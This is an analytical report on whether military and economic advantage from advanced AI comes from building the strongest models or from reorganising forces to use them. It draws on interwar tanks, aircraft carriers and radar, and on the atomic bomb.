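# Whether Advantage in Advanced AI Comes from Invention or from Operational Integration

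## What do invention, integration and advantage mean here?

Governments treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power, and the United States and China in particular compete over it. People who study that competition disagree about whether the advantage comes from building the strongest AI or from reorganising to use it well. Suppose two states have equally good AI models. One gives the models to its existing headquarters staff, who write the same reports faster. The other rebuilds its forces around them by connecting its data, retraining its officers, and changing who may approve a strike and how supplies reach the troops. If the rebuilt force then fights better, the models cannot be the reason, because both states have equally good ones. It is harder to compare the rebuilt force with a rival that has a much stronger model but an unreformed army. Historians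 of the years between the world wars often conclude that reorganising around tanks, aircraft carriers and radar mattered more than inventing them. Whether this will also be true of AI is an open question.

At the end of 2026, the case of equal models is close to real. American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese models that anyone can download are only months behind, according to *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a trade-press article published earlier in the year by The Cipher Brief. Armed forces have begun to use such models in their intelligence and targeting systems.

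### From invention to integration

Invention means creating a new technical capability; in AI, it is the research that produces a stronger model. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or organisation to use the result. Diffusion is the spread of a technology or technique from those who have it to those who do not, within or between countries. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes nearly the same distinctions but adds a stage after invention, the building of products, which it calls innovation. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Wire China that innovation is the first practical application of an invention. Students of armed forces often use the word for a new way of fighting, with or without a new machine. Writers from different fields may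 therefore seem to contradict each other because they use "innovation" to mean different things.

Integration asks more of an organisation than adoption does. It means changing doctrine, units, training, data and supply so that people can use a capability well in operations. Doctrine is an armed force's taught and shared account of how it will fight. The U.S. Air Force's *A Primer on Doctrine* describes it as official advice that commanders apply with judgement, which sets it apart from policy, since policy gives directions. (The primer also has a narrower, official sense of "integration": arranging forces so that they engage as a whole. A force can manage that with old equipment.)

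The US Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones shows that a military can adopt a technology and spread it to new units without integrating it well. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the attempt, drawing partly on Jake Steckler's own service in one of the squadrons. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade teamed Apaches with drones, and its commander put mission success at up to 95 percent, against 80 percent for either working alone. From 2014 the Army placed Apaches and Shadows under one command, and the drone spread to new units. But the Army still treated the helicopter pilot as the centre of the fight and gave that pilot, who was already busy, a second aircraft to worry about. Units started leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed, though the programme continued until 2025. A former Shadow operator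 told Steckler that infantry units had valued the same drone as a scout, while aviation units saw it as a liability.

The organisation was only partly to blame, because the Shadow itself was ageing, slow to launch and unable to fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Steckler thinks the pairing needed a drone designed for the job, which retraining could not have supplied.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme is another of his examples. It set out in 2023 to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered hundreds by its deadline. Units received the machines without new doctrine on how to fight with them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz offers a general explanation for such differences: a state needs both the money to buy or build a new military technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations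 to suit.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, similarly write of AI that pushes the leading edge of what current systems can do. A model can lose the label without getting worse, because more capable models appear. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, anyone can download and run. A research lead is the time since the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. If the follower's best model in December matches what the leader had in June, the lead is six months. The lead does not measure how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present model, or what either side does with the models it has.

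### Three kinds of advantage

"Advantage" is the most ambiguous term in the debate, because writers use it for at least three different things and often switch between them without saying so.

One meaning of advantage is battlefield effectiveness, or how well a force fights with what it has. *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, argues that a force which adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with superior firepower and equipment. Speed at a single task is a much narrower advantage, and a force can have it without achieving its war aims. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first thirty-eight days of the war with Iran, using an AI-supported system called Maven to speed up the work, but Steckler judges that this brought no strategic success.

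Another is long-run economic and military strength, which builds up over decades and could grow enormously even if the technology never helped the state win a battle. The important idea here is the general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only after the industries that adopt it make complementary changes. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues that advances of this kind and long shifts in economic strength have often moved the balance of power more than any particular weapon.

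Decisive advantage is a superiority so great that rivals can no longer resist or contest it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his 2014 definition, which requires "complete world domination". According to the essay, the claim that any AI technology could give a modern superpower such a position is a separate premise that needs its own defence. Some people doubt that claim. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a view on which AI may bring important military gains, but strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, such as drones.

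Whether advantage comes from invention or integration may well depend on the kind of advantage. Ding's evidence, for instance, concerns the productivity of whole economies over several decades. It could be sound and still be a poor guide to whether an eighteen-month lead would let one state disarm another.

### Does the gain go to the inventor or the best user?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme case for invention, which it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the speed of research depends on how good one's AI already is, so the leader improves faster than the follower and even a small gap widens. The leader also uses its AI for military research and develops, for example, a defence against nuclear missiles, or cyberattacks that disable a rival's means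 of retaliation. It can then easily neutralise its opponents and stop their AI programmes. Integration hardly appears in this account. The usual reason is that the AI in question is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, and such a system would presumably do much of the reorganising itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

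A milder version comes from the developers of frontier models. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper of May 2026, calls a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities "enormously advantageous". Anthropic sells such models and benefits if they are seen as important, though its claim may still be right. The paper's favourable scenario also has democracies leading in adoption and worldwide distribution, so it does not attribute advantage to invention alone.

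In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) argues that which country first introduces a major technology matters less than which countries adopt and spread it. He thinks no state can monopolise a foundational technology for long, so states differ mainly in how widely they use it. In his view, that depends more on a broad supply of competent engineers than on a few brilliant ones. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, his reply to Anthropic, he likens the company's policy writing to religious dogma, partly because he sees it as unwilling to consider contradictory evidence.

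Military writers have reached a similar conclusion. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that the ideas behind AI cross borders within months or even weeks, through open publication, released models and researchers who change jobs. If nobody can keep a discovery to themselves, the advantage goes to whoever has the resources to build on it and can field the result fastest. This is only partly an argument for integration, because computing power is one of those resources, and a state can have plenty of it and still have an ineffective army. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", what matters is speed of deployment, access to operational data and links with command systems. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) likewise treats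 the military rivalry between the US and China as a contest in adoption. In an interview with Pruet and colleagues, Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared armed forces to someone at a feast with a jaw wired shut, because they cannot absorb much of what is available to them.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because Aschenbrenner writes about AI far beyond human ability and Ding about a technology that spreads through an economy over decades. Both could be right about their own subject. They do disagree about the next several years, when models are very strong but people still run the organisations using them.

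A third possibility is that models and integration are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other, and the scarcer one determines who has the advantage. Goldman and Grossman (2026), a strategist at the National Security Agency and a data scientist at the University of Chicago, come close to this view when they argue that armed forces should race for "analytic superiority". They define this as the combined ability to collect data, build powerful models from it and deploy the models in military systems. The Air Force primer describes the same idea from the 1990s, when writers on the "revolution in military affairs" held that such a revolution required technology, organisation and doctrine.

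In a hypothetical example, a force is scored from 0 to 10 on its models and on its integration, and its effectiveness equals the lower score. A force with 9 for models and 3 for integration would have an effectiveness of 3. Better models would not help it, but one more point of integration would raise it to 4. A force with 4 for models and 8 for integration would stay at 4 until its models improved. Under this rule, whether a force gains more from invention or integration depends on which score is lower, and that can change from one year to the next.

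The rule is too strict, because a better model may make up for some poor organisation. Most of the dispute is probably about how much it can make up for. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that each advance in AI methods has cut the effort of applying computers to a new task. They deny that this has held for high-stakes work, where errors have serious consequences and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. If AI learns to handle such work by itself, integration will take little effort and having the strongest model will start to look decisive again.

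### What would count as evidence

A force that adopted a stronger model, changed little else and gained a great deal would be good evidence for the invention position. An unreformed force that beat a well-organised one because its models were superior would be even better evidence. The integration position is stronger if forces with equally good models get very different results and the differences follow training, data and doctrine. It is also stronger if followers keep matching each new capability before the leader has put it to use. If invention and integration are complements, the same new model should improve a reorganised force a lot and other forces only a little.

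Real cases rarely separate invention from integration so clearly. Steckler reports an American official's figures for Maven: software that recognises objects in images took it from fewer than a hundred targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's model Claude took it to 5,000. These figures don't show how much of the fivefold gain came from the better model, because Claude went into a system that had been in development since 2017, with operators whose work it could streamline, and nobody has compared this with a force that had Claude but not Maven. States with the best laboratories also tend to have the most money and data, so the military success of a leader in AI is weak evidence for either explanation. The informative cases are those in which one side has the stronger models and the other has the stronger organisation.

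Test scores are weak evidence of how well a model will work in practice. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that this tells us very little about whether it could practise law. The same caution applies to a model that does well on questions about tactics. Estes's claim about "good enough" models is more useful because it can be tested. It implies that, past some level, further improvements in the model should improve operations only slightly.

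Decisive advantage is the hardest to test because no state has ever gained one from AI, so the evidence has to be indirect. Pruet and colleagues ask whether capability rises gradually as a developer adds resources or jumps abruptly at certain thresholds, because only abrupt jumps would make a small lead so dangerous. Another sign is whether leads last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) challenges the assumption that a temporary advantage in speed becomes permanent, and cites the rapid convergence of American and Chinese models on a public ranking. That is fair evidence for the period it covers, but the dominance doctrine predicts a widening gap only once AI does most of the research, so a ranking from before that point cannot refute it.

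## What turned interwar inventions into military power?

Between 1918 and 1939, armies, navies and air forces tried to work out how to use machines that had mostly appeared during the First World War. German tank forces, American and Japanese aircraft carriers, and British radar are now the standard evidence that reorganising matters more than inventing. They are useful cases because one side sometimes had the better machine while the other had the better organisation, which is rare. However, the usual account oversimplifies them.

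### Armour: France and Germany in 1940

Britain invented the tank and first used it in battle in 1916, and France had its own the following year. Germany built about twenty before the war ended, and the Treaty of Versailles then banned it from having any. *Two Lectures*, by the military historian Williamson Murray (2002), describes German troops in the 1920s on manoeuvres with plywood-covered cars in place of tanks and motorcycles in place of aircraft.

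By 1940 Germany had real tanks, but France had more, with over 3,200 against about 2,400, according to World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*. The history blog Weapons and Warfare puts the German total at 2,600, of which 1,500 had only machine guns or 20 mm cannon, while the vast majority of Allied tanks had at least a 37 mm gun. German armour was at most 30 mm thick, compared with 60 mm on the French Char B and 55 mm on the Somua.

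These figures make the French look slightly stronger than they were. Their most common tank, the Renault R35, had good armour but a weak gun, and it moved at little more than walking pace because the army wanted it to accompany infantry. One of its two crewmen drove while the other commanded, loaded and fired. In the German Panzer III and IV, three men shared the turret, which left the commander free to look around and give orders. All German medium tanks could receive radio messages, and unit commanders could also transmit. Most French tank commanders had to use signal flags, according to Breaking Defense. Germany therefore won with tanks that had worse guns and armour but were better for coordinating many tanks at once.

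The reorganisation behind those tanks began before Germany had any. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army after the war, had to cut its officers from nearly 20,000 to 5,000, and he favoured the General Staff, an elite of trained planners, over decorated front-line soldiers. He also set up 57 committees to study the war and write short reports on what nobody had foreseen, how well pre-war ideas had worked, what the army had learned from the new weapons and which problems remained unsolved. In 1922 the army held its first exercise in mobile warfare, in the Harz mountains, four years before the first British one. Seeckt commented that mobility could make up for Germany's military weakness.

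In 1932 two senior generals, Werner von Fritsch and Ludwig Beck, rewrote the German army's basic field manual themselves. It was published in 1933 as *Truppenführung* (roughly, "leading troops"), and Murray considers it the finest combat manual ever written. It was written for the whole army rather than for tanks, and it expected infantry, artillery and the other arms to fight as a team under officers who used their own judgement. When Heinz Guderian, the army's best-known advocate of tanks, argued for armoured forces, his ideas fitted what most German officers already believed. From 1935 the army had a formation suited to this approach, the panzer division, which combined tanks with infantry, artillery, engineers and signallers who could keep up with them.

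Panzer divisions made up less than a tenth of the German army in 1940, and the rest of the army mattered too. Old-style infantry divisions advanced into northern Belgium and kept the French focused there. Further south, rifle regiments with artillery support fought their way across the river Meuse so that the tanks could follow.

The French army also studied the last war, but mainly the battles of 1918 that supported its existing doctrine of a slow, centrally controlled "methodical battle". In the mid-1930s its commander, General Maurice Gamelin, ruled that officers needed the High Command's approval to publish anything. One officer recalled that silence followed until 1940.

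Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, sending its main force through the Ardennes forest. The Allies expected the main attack farther north and sent their best forces into Belgium and the Netherlands to meet it. German troops crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel, behind the Allied armies, a week later. France fell in about six weeks.

### Doctrine or gamble?

*The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the official German history of the campaign, rejects the view that Germany won because the doctrine of fast armoured warfare it had worked out over twenty years beat a doctrine of slow warfare. The book, by the German army officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, first appeared in German in 1995. According to a 2006 review on HistoryNet, Frieser found that most German staff officers expected another long war of attrition, that the army hardly ever used the word "blitzkrieg", and that people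 applied it to the campaign afterwards to explain a victory that had astonished both sides. Germany had no strategy and gambled on the Ardennes plan instead, which a decent Allied performance should have stopped.

Other historians agree with much of this. In *Germany's new form of war*, Adam Tooze says that the Germans largely applied classical principles of war and took an astonishing risk by concentrating their whole air force on the first assault. The French also made many mistakes. Three days before the attack, General Huntziger, whose army held Sedan, said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there. A single second-line division guarded the sector, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*. The historian Lloyd Clark finds several moments when the French and British could have halted the advance, according to *Blitzkrieg*, a review of his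 book in the New York Journal of Books.

Frieser's account still supports the case for integration, because he credits the German victory to command rather than machines. German units typically acted on an order within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. The German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators. Its officers led from the front and often exceeded their orders. Erwin Rommel switched off his radio one night so that nobody could call him back. When General Weygand took over the French army, his new headquarters had one telephone, and its operator was at lunch from noon to two. Habits like the German ones take an army years to acquire. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* argues against calling the victory an accident, noting that Guderian had ordered the radios for the tanks. The HistoryNet reviewer also thinks Frieser overcorrects,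 since a campaign of surprise, speed and total commitment sounds to him rather like blitzkrieg.

The claim that reorganisation made the victory likely is harder to defend. The Allies sent their best troops north because they guessed wrong about where the enemy would come. Had they guessed better, the same panzer divisions might have been stuck in a long traffic jam in the Ardennes, and historians would now judge German doctrine a failure. Probably the French error created an opening, and German command exploited it before the French could recover. One campaign cannot show how often that would have worked.

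### Carriers: Britain's lead and how it lost it

No single country invented the aircraft carrier. The French inventor Clément Ader described a flat-topped ship with a hangar and lifts in 1909, and the American pilot Eugene Ely took off from a stationary cruiser in November 1910, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon*. But Britain did most to make the idea work. *Incubate Innovation* (Mayer, 2019) traces its experiments with ship-launched aircraft from 1913. By the end of the First World War, the Royal Navy had HMS Argus, which had a full-length flight deck. It had also lent the Americans a naval engineer, Stanley Goodall, whose work became the basis of their first carrier plans. The USS Langley, a converted coal ship that joined the US Navy in 1922, was not a major technical improvement on British designs.

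Japan learned from the British as well. A mission of former British naval airmen trained its navy's fliers from 1921, and in December 1922 Japan completed the Hōshō, the first finished ship designed from the start as a carrier. In the early 1920s, Britain had the most experience, and the other two were learning from it. By Mayer's account, the Royal Navy went from being the leading naval power to being clearly outclassed by both in roughly 25 years.

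The American effort started with war games at the war college in Newport, Rhode Island. Admiral William Sims had officers fight battles with miniature fleets, under rules that aviators helped set so that the simulated planes could do only what real ones could. The players noticed that battleships fire more or less continuously and can shift their fire from a sunken ship to the next, while a carrier's planes arrive together, drop their weapons and fly home. A carrier's strength therefore depends on how many planes it can launch in one strike, and the side that strikes first gains a large advantage. In a game late in 1923, one fleet launched 200 aircraft at the other and damaged its carriers and a battleship. The officers concluded that enemy carriers should be the first target.

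Murray stresses that they learned all this before the Navy had an operational carrier. That is fair if the Langley, an experimental ship, does not count. It was already in service but first took part in the annual fleet exercises in March 1925, according to Scot MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games*.

Joseph Reeves had run the tactics department at Newport, and in October 1925 he took command of the Langley. Her officers doubted that she could safely carry more than twelve planes. Reeves wanted many more, and the main difficulty was handling them on deck. A pilot who missed the arresting cables would run into anything parked ahead, so each plane had to go below before the next could land. Reeves's crew rigged a crash barrier across the deck so that planes could land behind it while others stood in front. He and his executive officer also divided the deck crew into teams, each with one job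 and a colour to show it, as American carriers still do. Naval Gazing (2025) describes how men in green freed the plane from the cable, men in blue pushed it forward under the direction of a man in yellow, and men in purple refuelled it.

Murray says that Reeves raised the number of planes the Langley could operate from 14 to 48 within a year. Mayer gives a rise from 12 to at least 42. Both accounts put the new number at about three and a half times the old one. Because the ship was the same, this is unusually close to a controlled trial of reorganisation, but it is not fully controlled because a refit had enlarged the flight deck by 1928. In an exercise that year, the Langley launched 35 planes in seven minutes.

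Two much bigger carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, joined the fleet at the end of 1927. The Navy had converted them from battle cruisers because the Washington Naval Treaty would otherwise have required it to scrap them. With Reeves's methods, each could carry more than 80 planes. Murray says this was over five times as many as British carriers had, but that can be true only of the smallest British ships, since HMS Courageous could carry about 48. Some of the American advantage came from the size of the hulls, which was an unintended result of the treaty.

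In Fleet Problem IX, an exercise in early 1929, Reeves took the Saratoga away from the battleships, slipped past the defenders and sent 83 planes against the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled that the canal had been hit and that the Saratoga had been sunk several times. The exercise was equally good evidence that a carrier could strike alone and that it might not survive doing so. Instructors from Newport often served as umpires, and they took such results back to the college and used them in the next year's games.

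The Royal Navy had carriers but used them mainly to scout for and support its battleships. For most of the interwar period, the Royal Air Force (RAF) controlled the navy's planes. The navy did see what carrier aircraft could do. In November 1940, twenty-one biplanes from a single British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. Thirteen months later, Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers against Pearl Harbor. Japan could apply much the same idea on a larger scale because in 1941 it had grouped its carriers into one striking force, which no other navy had done. Britain expected to fight within reach of land-based bombers, so its newest carriers gave up aircraft for armour.

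Luck played a part in the American success, which resembles Frieser's point about 1940. According to Mayer, American admirals on the eve of war wanted a balanced fleet and had not settled on the carrier as its centre. The attack on Pearl Harbor crippled the battleships but missed the carriers, which were at sea, so the Navy fought with what it had left. Six months later, with much help from codebreakers, it sank four Japanese carriers at Midway. The games and trials had given the Navy the ability to fight with carriers at the centre of the fleet when it suddenly had to.

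### Radar: better sets and a better system

In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer built a device that could detect ships by reflected radio waves, but shipping companies declined to buy it. By the early 1930s Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan were all working on radar. The Physics World book review *How Britain was saved by radar* calls the question of who invented radar futile and treats who made it matter as the better question.

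The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a Pentagon study of radar and atomic weapons, reports that in 1939 German and American radar prototypes were more advanced and more precise than almost all the British sets. Chain Home, the line of British coastal stations, was already considered obsolete. Its aerials stood on fixed masts and flooded a wide area with radio pulses. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, it lost sight of aircraft once they crossed the coast, low-flying ones could slip under it, and operators could misjudge the height and size of a raid. But it had a range of up to 200 miles, compared with about 75 for the German Freya set, and a more advanced set was not necessarily more useful to a country waiting for bombers.

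British work on radar began with the idea of using radio waves as a death ray. In early 1935 a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard was looking for any defence against bombers. Arnold Wilkins, who worked at a radio laboratory, calculated that radio waves could not disable an aircraft but might detect one. After a successful test in February, Air Vice-Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran the RAF's research, immediately secured £12,300 for the work. By December the Treasury had approved £60,000 for five stations.

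Dowding and Tizard saw that a warning was of little use unless it reached a pilot in time. From August 1936 they had fighters at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, practise interceptions on instructions from the ground. They planned the trials to last a few months, but the procedures for sorting reports, plotting the bombers and guiding the fighters were so poor that the trials went on for two years. Dowding insisted that officers and scientists work side by side, and the scientists began to study how people used the equipment as well as the equipment itself.

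In the system that resulted, each station telephoned its sightings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Stations often reported the same raid in different places, so the staff there compared the reports and settled on a single track. They passed the tracks to regional headquarters and then to local control rooms, where controllers talked to the pilots by radio. Volunteers of the Observer Corps followed the raiders by eye once they were inland, which the radar did not cover. A sighting could travel from a station to headquarters and out again in as little as four minutes. During exercises in the summer of 1939, the scientists noticed that tracks got lost when a raid crossed from one section to another, and they recommended that one officer in each control room work only on keeping tracks continuous. By the time war broke out, Britain had spent or committed £10 million on radar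 and had 18 stations working. It could also build on its air-defence system of 1918, which, Murray notes, lacked only radar.

When the German air force began its main assault on 13 August 1940, Britain had 30 Chain Home radar stations and 31 stations for detecting low-flying aircraft. Radar gave ample warning, so the fighters did not have to wear themselves out on standing patrols. On 15 August the Germans sent bombers from Norway and Denmark against north-east England, which they believed was lightly defended, but fighters were waiting for them. On the same day Hermann Göring, the German air commander, doubted whether further attacks on radar sites were worthwhile, since none of the sites had gone out of action. Murray attributes this to the Germans' failure to realise that the stations were parts of a larger system.

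German mistakes helped Britain, much as French mistakes had helped Germany. Attacks on the RAF's airfields were doing serious damage, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense study concludes that they might have defeated the RAF if Germany had not switched to bombing London in September. The comparison of the two countries is also a little unfair to the Germans, who planned to attack and so had less reason to build an air-defence network. Rivalry also held back German air defence, since the navy did not tell the air force that it had an effective radar for detecting aircraft.

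Britain's defence against night bombing complicates the case for integration. When the Germans began to bomb by night, the filter rooms, telephone lines and trained controllers were still in place but nearly useless, because controllers could not bring a fighter close enough for the pilot to see a bomber in the dark. During one raid on Birmingham in November 1940, the RAF had 100 aircraft up, and the only German loss was an accident. In January 1941 it flew 198 sorties for every bomber it shot down. New ground radars that could guide a single fighter, and an improved radar set small enough to fit in the aircraft, brought this down to 47. Crews and controllers had to learn new techniques to use them, but reorganising could not have solved the problem without the new radar.

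British anti-aircraft guns had the opposite problem. Army researchers put great effort into a radar to aim them, but nobody worked out how to connect it to the guns. Crews improvised links during the Battle of Britain, until a group of scientists under the physicist Patrick Blackett found a way to turn the radar's jumpy readings into a smooth track that gunners could follow. In autumn 1940 the guns fired more than 6,000 shells for each aircraft they destroyed, and by spring 1942 they fired 1,830. The radar was improving over the same months, so Blackett's group deserves only part of the credit.

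### Why some forces reorganised

Barry Posen, Stephen Rosen, and Williamson Murray with Allan Millett have each tried to explain why some armed forces change in peacetime and others do not.

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen assumes that large organisations, including armed forces, resist change and, left alone, refine what they already do. He argues that when a threat grows, politicians take more interest and push the armed forces into something new, often with the help of an unorthodox officer. Carlton Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, classes this as a theory of top-down, civilian-driven change.

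British air defence is Posen's strongest example. The RAF's leaders believed in bombers, but Neville Chamberlain's government made them give priority to fighters, largely against their advice. Yet Dowding had funded radar in 1935 and taken charge of the new Fighter Command in 1936, before Chamberlain was prime minister. The politicians seem to have increased the number of fighters and given them priority, while the RAF and the scientists it had invited in developed the air defence system.

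German armour fits Posen's theory less well. Seeckt's committees, the Harz exercise and the writing of the field manual all came before Hitler took power. Hitler later paid for rearmament, and in early 1940 he backed the Ardennes plan when the army's high command had preferred another. France is a problem for any theory based on threat alone, because no country had more reason to fear Germany. Posen answers that French politicians mostly left their army alone. Andrew Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, studied the US Army and Marine Corps from 1945 to 2001 and found that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for new doctrine. His cases are later and all American, but the German army of the 1920s supports the same conclusion.

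In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen focuses on change within the services. In his account, respected senior officers form a new theory of victory, an idea of what the next war will be like and how to win it. They then create a career path that lets younger officers who share the idea rise. The change is slow because it is complete only when those officers hold high command.

The development of American carriers fits Rosen's account closely. Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933, created a career path for pilots. After a government inquiry, the Morrow Board, only aviators could command carriers, and ambitious older officers went to flight school, including William Halsey, later one of the leading carrier admirals. In Britain, where the aircraft belonged to another service, naval pilots had no comparable route to the top. But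 even this case, Rosen's best, also gives Posen considerable support, because Moffett had secured the backing of leading Republican politicians before he took the job, and the rule about carrier command came from a board outside the Navy.

Rosen's argument about career paths explains little of the other two cases. Many successful panzer commanders came from other branches of the army. Rommel was an infantryman until the end of 1939 and led a panzer division across France in May 1940. The army did not need a separate career path for tank officers because German officers already shared a doctrine that tanks fitted. In British radar, civilian scientists and recently trained men and women in the plotting rooms did much of the new work, and neither group was on its way to high command.

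*Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), edited by Murray and Millett, compares seven kinds of warfare across several countries. In his lectures, Murray argues that successful forces tested their ideas honestly, in exercises where those ideas could fail, and prepared for a specific enemy, as the US Navy did for Japan. American and British bomber advocates planned against no specific enemy and did worse. Murray also thinks innovation worked better when it was gradual and stayed connected to the existing force. Guderian stayed within his army's way of thinking. J. F. C. Fuller, a British theorist of tank warfare, quarrelled with his army and left it, and Britain later had trouble with its armour in the desert war.

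Honest testing is the best-supported explanation. It took place at Newport, in the Harz and at Biggin Hill, where bad results extended the trials from a few months to two years. The French army, by contrast, used exercises to confirm what its commanders already believed. Having a particular enemy helps less than Murray suggests, since France had one too. It may give an organisation a definite problem to work on, but it does not ensure a good solution.

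Murray drew his conditions from famous successes, and he acknowledges that historians who work backwards from a great victory leave out the accidents and the arguments that could have gone the other way. It is also hard to say how much credit individuals deserve. In *Military innovation in peacetime*, the closing chapter of the 1996 volume, Barry Watts and Murray wonder whether it makes sense to separate individuals from their organisations. Reeves, for example, transformed the Langley, but he brought his ideas from Sims's war games, and he got the ship because Moffett, his friend and mentor, backed his move into aviation, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Let Sailors Be Tactical Incubators* recounts.

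Murray also doubts how far the interwar years can serve as a model. The First World War had already raised most of the right questions, senior officers had seen combat, and technology changed at a manageable pace. He thinks the period from 1872 to 1914 might have more in common with the twenty-first century. Electricity, the telephone, modern chemistry and the internal combustion engine all arrived in those years, and armies largely failed to understand what they meant until millions had died. If AI changes as fast as those technologies did together, militaries may not have twenty years for patient experiment.

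### Why reorganising paid

Stephen Biddle and Andrew Krepinevich are more concerned with what makes forces effective once they fight.

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) is about force employment, the doctrine and tactics an army follows in using its troops and weapons. He argues that modern firepower kills anyone who moves in the open, so since about 1918 armies have survived by using methods he calls the modern system. Attackers use cover, disperse into small units and combine infantry, artillery and armour so that each protects the others. Defenders spread their positions in depth and keep reserves. Better weapons mostly increase the losses of armies that do these things badly. Gallo uses the term similarly, treating doctrine and organisation as inputs that combine with tactics to produce force employment.

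Sedan fits Biddle's theory well. The defence there was thin, and the best Allied troops were far to the north when they were needed as a reserve. The Germans who crossed the Meuse were infantry with artillery support, fighting much as they had learned to in 1918. Frieser's objection is also somewhat weaker here, because the French errors are part of Biddle's explanation. The French guessed wrong about where the attack would fall, and they lacked the depth and reserves with which a defence can survive that mistake.

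Biddle limited his theory to land warfare, and the other two cases suggest why he was right. Skill can make up for a weaker gun more easily than for being unable to see the enemy. In the Langley trials, better use made one ship much stronger. But in the winter of 1940, the RAF's night fighters had skilled crews and an excellent control system and still could not find the enemy.

Krepinevich argues in his 1994 essay "Cavalry to Computer" that a revolution in warfare needs four things together: new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of operating and an organisation adapted to them. This is the idea of complements introduced at the start of this report, with four parts instead of two. Krepinevich's list explains the radar failures particularly well. Britain lacked the technology for night defence and a new way of operating its anti-aircraft guns. Germany had the technology and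 the radar sets in 1939 but no organisation to use them together.

Krepinevich's scheme is hard to refute, because one can nearly always find a missing element after a defeat. It also leaves open how much of each element a force needs. The three cases give a rough answer for technology. Engineers of the time could have built better tanks than Germany's in 1940, a better carrier than the Langley and a better radar than Chain Home. But each was good enough for its intended job, and beyond that point its users gained more from radios, deck crews or telephone lines than they would have from thicker armour or a sharper radar beam. The early night fighters were not yet good enough for their job, so the gain there came from invention.

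Good equipment does not quickly bring a rival level once it has fallen behind in organisation. Germany began the war with better radar than Britain. But by Murray's account, it had no true air-defence system until British bombers devastated Hamburg in July 1943 and forced it to create one. Britain had by then had a working system for nearly four years.

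## When does the interwar lesson fail?

The lesson that historians draw from tanks, carriers and radar could be wrong in at least three ways. An invention might be so powerful that its owner wins without much reorganising. Reorganising might weaken a force. Or good organisation might have mattered more between the wars than it normally does. There is some evidence for each possibility.

### Inventions that the enemy lacked

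The atomic bomb is the obvious counter-example, because no change to Japan's units or doctrine could have made up for not having one. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The American monopoly lasted four years, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, which it had built with help from spies inside the American project.

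The American forces had to change very little to use the atomic bomb. In December 1944 they formed one special unit, the 509th Composite Group, with about 1,800 people and fifteen modified B-29 bombers, and its pilots practised a sharp turn to escape the blast. The Manhattan Project took enormous organisation, with about 130,000 workers at its peak and a cost of around $2 billion, but all of that went into inventing the bomb.

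Even so, the bomb depended on more than invention. The B-29 had cost more to develop and build than the bomb did, and it could reach Japan only because American forces had captured islands within range the year before. Historians also disagree about how much the bombs did to bring about the surrender, since the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. The monopoly then gave the United States less leverage than one might expect. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the United States had about fifty bombs.

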